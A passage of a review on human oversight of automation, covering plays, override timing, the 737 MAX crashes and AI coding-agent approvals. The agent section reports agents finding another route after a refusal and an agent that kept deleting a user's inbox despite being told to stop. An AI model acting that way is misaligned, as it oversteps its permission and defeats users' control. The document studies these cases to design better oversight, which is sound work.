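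A later project gave a single operator more vehicles and much more capable software. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes a control station from which the operator directs a dozen vehicles on land, on water and in the air to defend a simulated military base. A play defines what one or more vehicles should do, and the software helps choose the vehicles, plans their routes and recommends courses of action. The operator can also take more detailed control.

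Draper and colleagues concluded from their evaluation that the approach supports effective management of all twelve vehicles. This doesn't correct the RoboFlag result, because IMPACT combined plays with planning software that automated much of the work, and its operator did not face an opposing team of equal size. The evaluation therefore supports the control station as a whole, but doesn't show how much the plays contributed.

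Both projects had one operator. *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) examined play delegation where several operators control several drones. One operator's play may require a drone that another operator is using, so the operators also need a rule about who has priority.

### Three modes of acting

A play still leaves open how much the machine may do at each step without asking. A working agreement settles this in advance. In NASA's later design, which Shively presented in 2021, an agreement puts the machine in one of three modes. The dispatch examples here are invented:

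| Mode | What the machine does | If the operator does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | Acts and informs the operator | The action stands | Sends a pilot the latest weather report |
| Veto | Presents one solution and carries it out unless the operator intervenes | The machine acts | Moves a flight around a storm on a slightly longer route |
| Select | Presents several options and waits | Nothing happens | Offers Cheyenne and Denver for a sick passenger |

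Veto and Select differ mainly in what the machine does when the operator is silent. Suppose a dispatcher handles six diversions in 50 minutes, one at a time, and spends four minutes on each. If the machine opens a one-minute veto window at a random moment, the window will fall entirely within a diversion if it opens during that diversion's first three minutes. Those minutes add up to 18 of the 50, so there is a 36% chance that the dispatcher is working on something else for the whole window, in which case the machine would treat the silence as consent.

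Select avoids this, but it can delay an urgent decision while the aircraft burns fuel. Designers should therefore choose the mode for each task based on whether an unchecked action or a delay would do more harm when the operator is busy.

An agreement can also depend on conditions. A driver's agreement with a navigation system might read in full:

> On the drive home, if a route that stays on freeways is expected to save more than ten minutes and has at least a 90% chance of being faster, take it and tell me. If the faster route uses side streets, ask me when the car is stopped, and stay on the current route until I answer. If the traffic data are more than five minutes old, change nothing. If I say "go back", return to the earlier route and make no more changes on this trip.

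The ten-minute threshold would not be enough by itself, because a route can save time on average but still often be slower. For example, a new route with a 60% chance of saving 24 minutes and a 40% chance of losing 6 would save an average of 0.6 × 24 − 0.4 × 6 = 12 minutes. That meets the threshold, but the driver would get home later on four trips out of ten, so the 90% condition rules the route out. The driver also needs to be able to see which agreement is in force, since it is easy to forget a rule made weeks earlier.

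### Final execution and the path to full autonomy

NASA researchers' accounts of the human's role in these agreements are hard to reconcile. Battiste and colleagues write that operators can delegate tasks through plays, "but only the human can execute the final action." In their ground station, only the operator could carry out the planner's recommendations. Shively, by contrast, presented working agreements as "A Path to Full Autonomy", in which the structure of the tasks stays the same but people do less of the work as automation improves and trust increases. A diversion might move from Select to Veto and eventually to Auto, where the machine executes the final action.

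These positions could apply to different periods, because Battiste and colleagues expect the human to keep this responsibility only "for the near future". The operator could also be said to remain in charge in Auto mode by deciding which tasks go there, but this is a much weaker kind of control. An operator who no longer approves diversions examines fewer of them closely and so has less basis for judging when to take the task back, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

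Increased trust is also a poor reason to move a task to Auto, since people can come to trust an unreliable machine. The machine's record is a better guide, but it has to be long. If a planner has made no serious errors in *n* similar cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of serious errors is about 3/*n*, by a standard rule of thumb. After 300 storm diversions without a serious error, the limit is about 1%. After 40 medical diversions, it is about 7.5%. If future cases resemble past ones, there could therefore be good evidence for moving routine tasks to Auto long before there is for rare emergencies.

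### Guessing at the operator's intent

NASA's texts also differ on whether the machine should infer what the operator wants. The 2017 papers recommend that designers keep such inferences to a minimum, and plays make many of them unnecessary. In 2021, Shively described a more fluid arrangement. The machine has default tasks for normal operations, and the operator changes the division of work by acting, for example by taking the stick and flying the aircraft. He noted that this requires some inference of intent, which "can be problematic".

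One action can have several meanings. A pilot who moves the stick may want to fly the rest of the approach by hand, may want to make only a small correction, or may have touched it by accident. In December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed in the Everglades after its crew, dealing with a landing gear light, did not notice a slow descent. Pressure on the control column could switch off the autopilot's altitude hold, and investigators thought a pilot had probably done this unintentionally.

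Designers can replace much of the guessing with a fixed convention that the pilot knows. For example, a push above a certain force for half a second could always disconnect the autopilot, and a voice could announce that the pilot has control. An accidental push could still disconnect it, but the announcement would give the pilot a chance to notice. This is similar to the CRM practice in which both pilots say aloud who has the controls. The 2017 aim of minimizing inference is therefore still sound, even if a machine that responds to an operator's actions can't avoid inference altogether.

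### The case for letting the machine decide

The best argument for adaptive automation is that operators find it hard to delegate when they are overloaded, as Hussein and colleagues warned. The operator first has to notice the overload, and sometimes cannot delegate at all. For example, many F-16 fighters have a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, and it has to act without permission because the pilot may be unconscious.

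Adaptive automation also has some experimental support. *Teaming with Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies since 2000, found that it reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust was healthier when an event or the operator's state triggered the change, and when operators could see the change and quickly override it. Changes triggered by poor performance carried risks if they were opaque or badly timed. These conditions bring adaptive automation closer to NASA's position, since an operator who can see and reverse each change still has considerable control over the division of work.

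*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) reports that Li and colleagues tested teams of people and AI agents in a game where each depended on the other. Agents that recognized the person's role, and noticed when it changed, did better than agents that kept one role or switched at random. This is evidence against a fixed division of work, but an agent that changed roles when the person told it to would have been a more useful comparison for NASA's proposal.

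Supporters of operator direction can reply that operators can do much of the delegating before the work gets busy. The F-16 system, for example, works much like a standing agreement because pilots know in advance when it will act. A person can also watch for overload. In NASA's plans for fleets of uncrewed aircraft, each operator commands several aircraft, and a manager monitors the operators' workload and performance. Unlike a sensor, a manager can ask whether an operator needs help, but the extra person costs money and the question interrupts the operator.

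Preparation does not help with events that no play covers. Suppose a passenger falls ill on a flight that also has an open cargo door. The medical play favours a nearby trauma centre, while a play for the door might favour a long runway, and neither has suitable weights for both problems. The dispatcher can adjust one of the plays or return to directing individual tasks. Both take time, and someone under pressure may instead call the play that fits best and accept its assumptions. An adaptive system is not an obvious solution, because its designers may not have foreseen the combination either. But people did best in RoboFlag when they had both plays and manual control, which is a good reason to keep the individual controls.

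People's preferences may also depend on how predictable the work is. *Adapt and Overcome* surveyed 103 people about AI teammates in incident response and interviewed 22 of them. It concluded that an agent's autonomy could vary over the team's work cycle, depending on how formal and predictable the tasks are. Participants responded to written scenarios, so the study covers what people would accept, not how well they would perform. A team could apply this idea through working agreements, with one set of rules for routine phases and another for the rest.

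### STARS: setting limits for a satellite

The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space programme (STARS), a three-year project of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, applied operator direction to a machine-learning system that controls simulated satellites as they inspect other spacecraft. A neural network, trained in simulation by rewarding it for good results, proposes movement commands, and a separate safety filter passes each command on or changes it. The operator supervises from the ground and can send scripted commands that override both the network and the filter.

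One version of the filter makes the smallest change to the network's command that keeps the satellite within its safety limits. It does this by finding the command *u* that minimizes ‖*u*<sub>desired</sub> − *u*‖² within those limits, where *u*<sub>desired</sub> is the network's command. Suppose the speed limit near another spacecraft is 0.2 metres per second plus 0.002 for every metre of distance. At 100 metres, the limit is 0.4 metres per second. If the network's command would raise the speed to 0.6, the filter reduces the thrust enough to keep it at 0.4.

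In the planned interface, operators can set the values of such limits, rank them by priority and turn some of them off. They can also state a preference for saving time or fuel, compare the trajectories that different trained networks propose, and choose one or substitute their own plan. Because operators enter their goals directly in STARS, Hobbs and colleagues contrast it with Li's game, in which the agents had to learn the person's goals.

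Directing the network during a mission proved harder. The team had hoped to let operators change the weights of the network's goals in real time. In simulation, a network trained over a range of weights followed the operator's preferences and used much less fuel than the baseline networks, but the method was not mature enough to include in the interface. The operator instead chooses a network with suitable priorities and can then direct few of its specific actions. The NASA dispatcher therefore has more influence over the diversion planner's priorities once work has started than this operator has over the network's.

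STARS tested the algorithms much more thoroughly than the operator's part. The team ran simulations, timed the software on spacecraft processors and built a laboratory where drones imitate the motion of satellites. The team also developed a prototype interface and mock-ups with members of the US Space Force, but Hobbs and colleagues left studies of the interface's effectiveness for later. Their results therefore suggest that it is feasible to put safety limits around a learned controller, but do not show whether operators can choose good limits or keep track of what the satellite is doing.

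Those studies should examine how a network behaves after an operator turns off a safety limit. In one of the training experiments, networks that trained with the safety filter on came to depend on it in risky situations, unless the training penalized them each time it intervened. An operator who turns off a limit may therefore get a network that has never learned to respect that limit by itself. The interface should warn the operator about this before accepting the change.

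## Override and redirection when time is short

Operators usually have time to think when they set a satellite's limits or prepare a play. If those limits or plays turn out to be wrong, operators can use an override, which is any action they take to cancel or replace what the machine is doing. They often have only seconds to do this.

### Forms of override

Suppose one person supervises drones that carry medical supplies between hospitals. If a delivery goes wrong, the supervisor can intervene in five ways:

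| Form | What the supervisor must know | What the drone does next | Safe state | How work restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Whether it can hold position there, and for how long | Ends the task | Hovering with enough battery, or on clear ground | The supervisor checks the cause and gives a deliberate restart |
| Veto | What it is about to do, and the deadline for objecting | Drops that action and keeps to its current plan | The current plan, if it is still safe without the change | The drone proposes something else, or the supervisor does |
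| Change of goal or constraint | What the plan gets wrong, such as a closed landing pad | Makes a new plan and displays it | Hovering, or the old route if that is still safe | The supervisor confirms the new plan |
| Partial manual control | Which functions change hands | Holds height and balance while the supervisor steers | Hovering if the steering input stops | The supervisor hands steering back and the drone confirms it |
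| Full manual control | Speed, height, battery and which protections are now off | Stops steering but keeps giving warnings | Whatever the supervisor can fly to; automatic landing if the radio link fails | The supervisor re-engages the software once the drone is within its limits |

Interventions near the bottom of the table require much more knowledge. A supervisor needs only one good reason to veto a landing site, but needs an up-to-date picture of the whole flight to take full manual control. Someone who has only been monitoring often lacks that picture, so changing a constraint may be safer than taking over, provided the software can still plan properly.

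*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor et al., 2026) collects 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research. One is that the operator be able to override the automation and assume "partial or full manual control". Eleven concern override and shutdown, and only four concern starting the system, which includes restarting it after a stop. One of those four allows a robot to resume after a failure only if someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace, so nobody can set it moving while standing within its reach. Restarting probably deserves more attention than it gets in these requirements, because the cause of the stop may still be there.

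### When stopping is dangerous

A conveyor belt is usually safe when it stands still, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. It can circle instead of stopping, but that uses fuel. A drone with rotors can hover, but with eight minutes of battery left it can do so safely for less than eight minutes. Cutting power to the motors would stop the drone's work at once, but the drone would fall on whatever is below.

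The method of stopping matters even for machines on the ground. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes cutting power immediately, braking under power before cutting it, and braking with the power left on. A robot arm holding a heavy part may need power to keep its grip.

A normally safe manoeuvre can also be wrong in a particular case. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, but its software misclassified the collision and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over usually makes sense because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but in this case the car should have stayed where it was.

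A designer therefore has to define a safe state for each phase of the task and specify who does what once the machine reaches it. For failures, Mavridou and colleagues want the requirements to state who stabilizes the system, who diagnoses the fault and who decides what happens next. In their analysis, the robot typically detects the failure, the human chooses the response and the two carry it out together. The drone, for example, could level itself and hover while the supervisor decides whether it should land in a car park or fly home.

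### The time condition

An override works only if everything that has to happen first fits into the time before harm occurs:

*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>understand</sub> + *t*<sub>choose</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> + *t*<sub>respond</sub> ≤ *T*

The machine detects the hazard. The operator then notices the alert, understands the situation, chooses a response and enters it. The machine then carries out the response. *T* is the time from when the hazard becomes detectable until it is too late to prevent harm.

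Suppose a helicopter appears on a course that will cross the drone's path in 12 seconds. The figures are invented:

| Step | Without preparation | With a prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| The drone detects the helicopter | 2 s | 2 s |
| The supervisor notices the alert | 2 s | 2 s |
| The supervisor understands the situation | 5 s | 3 s, together with choosing |
| The supervisor chooses a response | 2 s | included above |
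| The supervisor enters the command | 1 s | 1 s |
| The drone moves clear | 2 s | 2 s |
| Total | 14 s | 10 s |

Without a prepared response, the supervisor acts two seconds too late. Better sensors would hardly help, because even instant detection would only cut the total to 12 seconds, which leaves no margin. The prepared response is a play that makes the drone descend and hold. The alert includes a single button that starts the play, so the supervisor only has to judge whether it fits the situation.

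This leaves a margin of only two seconds, so the prepared response also fails if the supervisor is reading another screen and takes more than four seconds to notice the alert. The drone needs only four seconds to detect the helicopter and move clear, so it could leave the decision to the supervisor for most of the remaining eight and then descend by itself. This reverses a veto window, because the person gets the first chance to act and the machine takes over only if they don't.

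### How long drivers take to resume control

The best measurements of these times come from cars. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself and the driver may do something else, but must take over when the car signals.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from a request to take control, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, with condition means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

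The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it doesn't show that those drivers were incapable of reacting faster. People tend to use the time they have. In experiments that compared a long warning with a short one, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had the long one. Other differences give designers more to work with:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
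|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Second takeover compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration compared with a visual request alone | 1.41 s faster |
| Eyes closed beforehand compared with staying alert | 1.19 s slower |

Each of the last two results is based on five or fewer studies. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars, and Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) point out in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that times on the road can differ substantially from those in simulators.

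A designer who relies on the average of 2.72 seconds can also overlook the slow drivers. Takeover times are typically right-skewed, so a minority of drivers take much longer than average. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. One driver in twenty would then need more than 5.8 seconds, and one in a hundred more than 8.

These times end with the driver's first deliberate input, before the manoeuvre is complete. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, therefore define the time budget as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the experiments they compared, the recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds and exceeded the takeover time by 6 seconds on average. One study tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below its chosen limit. With a 4-second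 buffer, the budget for 99 out of 100 drivers in the invented distribution would be about 12 seconds, compared with the 7 seconds that experiments commonly use.

Drivers who react quickly don't necessarily react well. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning but most safely with 7. Another study it cites found that situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds. However, Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

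Some cars give drivers far less warning than any of these experiments did. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests of two vehicles in situations their lane-keeping systems could not handle. One requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. A driver relying on the request would have had almost no chance of preventing the departure.

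UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping systems, requires the car to stop itself if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. The car must intensify this request, called a transition demand, within four seconds of issuing it. If the driver still does not take control, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, with a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared.

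In the invented distribution, ten seconds would be enough for about 19 drivers in 20, with a four-second buffer, and the automatic stop covers the others. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and another 160 while braking. To stop before a foreseeable event, such as the end of the permitted road, it therefore has to start the demand more than half a kilometre ahead. The car cannot guarantee ten seconds' warning when a lorry sheds its load just in front. The regulation requires the car to handle an imminent collision itself, so the driver is not the main safeguard against sudden hazards.

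### How the override failed on the 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had a way to override the software that contributed to its two crashes. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could counter these adjustments with electric trim switches on the control wheel, or turn off the electric trim motor with two cutout switches.

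On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (2019), the captain countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times. His trim switches interrupted MCAS, the automated system causing these movements, but it could start again five seconds after he released them. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed less, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

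The pilots did not know about MCAS, which was not in their manuals. The previous day, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, used the cutout switches and reached their destination, so the override could work. But MCAS moved the trim in separate bursts, which did not look much like the continuous runaway pilots learn to recognize. The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and airspeed and altitude alerts, which competed for the crew's attention.

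The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the unwanted tail movement but not the sensor failure behind it, so the test pilots never faced the other alerts that such a failure causes. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that the certification assumptions gave pilots about four seconds to respond, and that one Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing therefore had evidence that pilots could take more than twice as long to respond as its safety case allowed.

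In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did use the cutout switches. They then had to move the tail by turning a wheel by hand, which is very hard at high speed because of the air pressure on the tail. Flight data show electric trim inputs shortly before the end, so the crew had evidently turned the trim motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The US safety board later objected that Ethiopia's final report gave too little attention to the crew's performance, including their handling of engine power.

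Whatever the crew's share of the responsibility, to use the override they had to identify a function they had little information about, and then rely on a manual alternative they could barely use. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once per event, and is limited so that pilots can always counter it with the control column.

### When the machine should overrule the operator

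Sometimes the human cannot respond at all, which complicates the view that the human's decision should always prevail, a view the MAX crashes seem to support. The experts Mavridou and colleagues consulted thought a robot may need to guide a person or temporarily take over, especially when there is error, uncertainty or time pressure.

The best case for letting a machine override its operator when time is short is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system in F-16 fighters, which the US Air Force began to install in 2014. It continuously predicts where an emergency pull-up would take the aircraft and compares that path with a stored terrain map. At the last safe moment, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016, a trainee over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system recovered the aircraft from a steep dive while his instructor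 shouted at him over the radio. The Air Force credits the system with saving several other pilots.

Its developers gave it three priorities in a fixed order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because fighter pilots often fly low deliberately and would turn off a system that interfered with normal flying. The system waits until the last moment to act, which gives competent pilots time to recover by themselves and avoids most unnecessary activations. A conscious pilot who judges the manoeuvre to be a mistake can also cancel it.

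MCAS and the F-16 system both move an aircraft without the pilot's approval, but F-16 pilots know their system exists, it acts briefly, and the harm it prevents is nearly certain. These are reasonable conditions for letting a machine override its operator. They are hard to meet outside aviation, because few other machines have such a clear danger to detect or such a reliable manoeuvre for escaping it. For example, a planning system that overruled a dispatcher's choice of hospital would meet none of them.

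A machine can resist the operator's input instead of taking over. In normal operation, an Airbus limits how far the pilot can bank or pitch the aircraft, however hard the pilot pulls. Boeing's 777 makes the controls heavier near the limit, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed it. The Airbus approach protects better against panicked input, while Boeing's lets the pilot go past the limit in an emergency the designers did not foresee. Boeing's approach is closer to NASA's idea of operator direction, although a pilot can also exceed the limit by mistake.

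### Accidental and mistaken overrides

An operator can override the system by accident, for example by bumping the steering wheel with a knee. To prevent this, Regulation 157 requires the steering input to exceed a threshold of force and duration before it overrides the car. A hinged cover on a switch also guards against accidental use. These protections slow the operator down, so they suit actions that are dangerous if triggered by accident better than ones that are dangerous if delayed. Where stopping is safe, a large unguarded stop button is best, and the designer should add the extra steps to the restart instead.

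In a mistaken override, the operator acts deliberately but has misunderstood the situation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically to cool the reactor. The operators misread the water level as too high and cut back the flow, and part of the core melted. A guarded switch would not have prevented this, because the operators cut the flow on purpose.

A better defence is to show the likely consequence before or during the override. The drone could respond to a landing command with "School playground below, hold button to land". If there is no time for a warning, it helps if the operator can reverse the action, so that a mistake causes a few seconds' delay instead of the loss of an aircraft. Regulation 157 goes further in one case and allows the car to reduce or suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. The car's detection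 must be very reliable, because an error would remove control when the driver most needs it.

### How people interrupt and redirect software agents

AI coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many pause before certain actions and wait for approval. This looks safer than a veto window because the action doesn't go ahead if the developer doesn't respond, but the developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

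Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most commands are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can compare with the original request, and the user sees it before the agent has put much work into the wrong approach.

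Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to support making the checker the default, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims and notes that the checker would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

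Independent work supports the finding about fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the action went through automatically, for example because users had turned approval requests off. In 31, the request did not give users enough information to decide. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever is inside that file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in real products show a raw command like this one on a single line, while previews of changes and readable plans appear mainly with other kinds of approval.

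In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70% against 43%), even after adjustment for how much they used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample does not represent developers in general, but warning people about the risks seems unlikely to solve the problem.

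Developers appear to move from approving each step to watching and interrupting. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of usage data, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, but it could also reflect which users keep using the product, or experienced users taking on harder tasks that go wrong more often.

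Most interruptions are more like a change of goal or constraint than an emergency stop. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. An interface should therefore make it as easy to redirect the agent as to halt it.

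A refusal alone does not redirect an agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal. If a developer refuses to let an agent delete a folder because it holds important data, the agent may try to empty the folder with a different command. The developer has to be able to add the reason for the refusal as a constraint that the software enforces.

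An experiment with non-programmers gave a discouraging result for working agreements as a way to reduce the number of requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

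The group with standing rules saw fewer requests than the group that had to approve each action, about 11 instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points less overreach. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The experiment shows that a working agreement saves little attention if people mostly use it to postpone decisions. The three designs differed in several ways, so it doesn't show why people approved more under their own rules.

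Even a simple stop command can fail. Yan cites a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A typed instruction is just more text for the model to interpret, whereas a stop control outside the model can cut off its access to the mailbox whatever the model does. Keeping deleted messages for a month also helps, because it lengthens *T* in the time condition from seconds to weeks. When Wu and colleagues asked what would justify more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

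### Rating meaningful human control

The developers who approved a dangerous command had the power to refuse it, but it is doubtful whether they were in control. Under the definition Shively presented in 2021, human control is meaningful when people can make informed choices in time to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't.

He proposed measuring this by asking operators to rate five conditions from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("absolutely"):

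- Range of options: did they have the responses they needed?
- Temporal availability: did they have time to assess the situation and respond?
- Interface layout: did the interface support an efficient and effective workflow?
- Information availability: did they have the information they needed to respond?
- Workload: was it low enough for them to respond appropriately?

A sixth question asks whether they felt able to exert meaningful human control overall.

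The separate ratings are useful because each suggests a different remedy. An operator who gives time a low score needs earlier warnings or prepared responses, while one who gives options a low score might need a way to change a constraint. The lowest rating is a better guide than the average, which would hide the problem. An operator who rates time 1 and everything else 7 has an average of 5.8 but could not have prevented the harm.

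The main weakness is that operators can rate only what they noticed. The dispatcher who accepts an airport because the screen doesn't show that the weather feed is dead might give 7 for information. Someone who approves a destructive command without reading it might give 7 for time because they finished in half a second. The outcome also affects memory, so an operator whose guess happened to work may remember having more control than one whose guess failed.

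Evaluators can check several of the ratings against records. They can compare the time from alert to response with the time available, plant a fault to see whether operators detect it, and test in simulation whether any available option would have worked. If operators rate their control highly but miss most of the planted faults, their ratings are evidence of overconfidence.

A questionnaire given to one operator may also miss control that other people exercise. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of research on military teams describes meaningful human control as something that several people may exercise at different moments. Years before any particular flight, the F-16's developers decided when the aircraft may take over. An unconscious pilot would score 1 on every item, even though the system did what the developers intended. Shively left open how to define and measure meaningful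 human control and where it belongs in the cycle of design and operation. In his list of the principles built into NASA's control station for fleets of uncrewed aircraft, he added "hopefully" after meaningful human control.

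## Experiments that tested the three requirements together

NASA tested the three requirements together in its simulated dispatch station. Brandt and colleagues had six people follow up to 30 airliners through two 50-minute scenarios, one with the teaming features and one without. All six preferred the version with the features, but there is much less evidence that the features helped them choose better airports.

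### Why NASA added the features

The station came out of research on whether an airliner could fly with one pilot instead of two. A second pilot shares the work and provides a backup, so NASA looked to automation and people on the ground to fill that role. Battiste and colleagues report that as the team automated more of the station, participants came to distrust the automation and were unsure why it made its suggestions.

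Five dispatchers and five airline pilots took part in the last trial before the teaming features were added. They said the station's new alerts made monitoring less work, and one praised being able to check a recommended airport against its weather broadcast. However, they had significant problems with the planner's risk ratings, so the researchers tried to make the planner's reasoning easier to see and correct.

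### The flight-following study

The six participants in the 2017 study were four dispatchers, with a median of 11 years' experience, and two airline pilots, each with more than 10,000 flying hours. After about three and a half hours of training, they worked through both scenarios. Some started with the teaming features and others without, so that practice would not favour either version. Researchers played the pilots of the simulated aircraft and introduced problems such as a lavatory fire, an open cargo door or a sick passenger. Each scenario required about six diversions.

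The two versions of the station had a lot in common:

| Part of the station | With the teaming features | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Plays that start the planner | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked list of airports | Yes | Yes |
| Checklist | On screen, with tasks for operator and machine | On paper |
| Factors behind each recommendation | In a table, in units such as nautical miles | Not in the list |
| Weights | Visible and adjustable | Preset, with no adjustment |

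After each scenario, participants rated the planner and their own decisions from 1 to 9. In the table below, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the features had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below .05.

| Statement | With features | Without | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that the diversions they chose were appropriate | 7.83 | 6.33 | .01 |
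| Confident in the planner's recommendations | 6.67 | 5.33 | .17 |
| Found the recommendations acceptable | 6.67 | 5.33 | .12 |
| Would rely on a recommendation without hesitation | 5.67 | 5.17 | .41 |
| Would rely on the planner in a hard, urgent task | 8.00 | 7.33 | .24 |

Only the first difference was significant. The reported statistics imply that its 95% confidence interval is about 0.6 to 2.4 points, so the features probably raised people's confidence, but by an uncertain amount. Higher confidence is an improvement only if the decisions are good enough to justify it.

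At the end, participants compared the two versions on a scale from 1 (without the features) to 9 (with them). Their ratings averaged 8.50 for overall preference, 8.67 for situation awareness and 8.33 for lower workload. They wanted a tool like this for real flights but were reluctant to let the planner make diversion decisions for them, and one said it still "needs some TLC to be trusted".

In a presentation of the study, Brandt and colleagues also listed problems. Participants did not always understand the goal of a play and thought the station made too many announcements. The station also gave little help in avoiding diversions, which airlines dislike. The first problem is the most important for the requirements, because a play cannot convey the operator's goal to the machine if the operator doesn't know the play's goal.

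### What the participants did

In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, a separate group (Strybel, Keeler and colleagues) analysed the participants' behaviour. They used cameras on the displays to measure where participants looked, and timed how long they took to send a new route. They could time only the roughly three events per scenario that had a clear beginning and end.

| Average per change of flight plan | With features | Without | *p* |
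|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 101.2 s | 63.7 s | .026 |
| Looking at the planner | 53.6 s | 27.5 s | .009 |
| Looking at the traffic map | 38.0 s | 20.7 s | .10 |
| Looking at other displays | 9.6 s | 15.5 s | .06 |

Participants therefore took about 37 seconds longer per change with the teaming features. Over six diversions, this would add nearly four minutes to a 50-minute scenario. Moving the sliders explains only part of the extra time. When participants did not move the sliders, they still looked at the planner for 41.9 seconds, although this was not significantly different from the other version (*p* = .08).

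Strybel and colleagues asked whether the additional time led to better solutions, but nobody scored the chosen airports, so the published data do not show that decisions improved. The extra half minute could be justified for a sick passenger if it leads to a better hospital, but it could be dangerous during a fire on board if the choice of airport stays the same.

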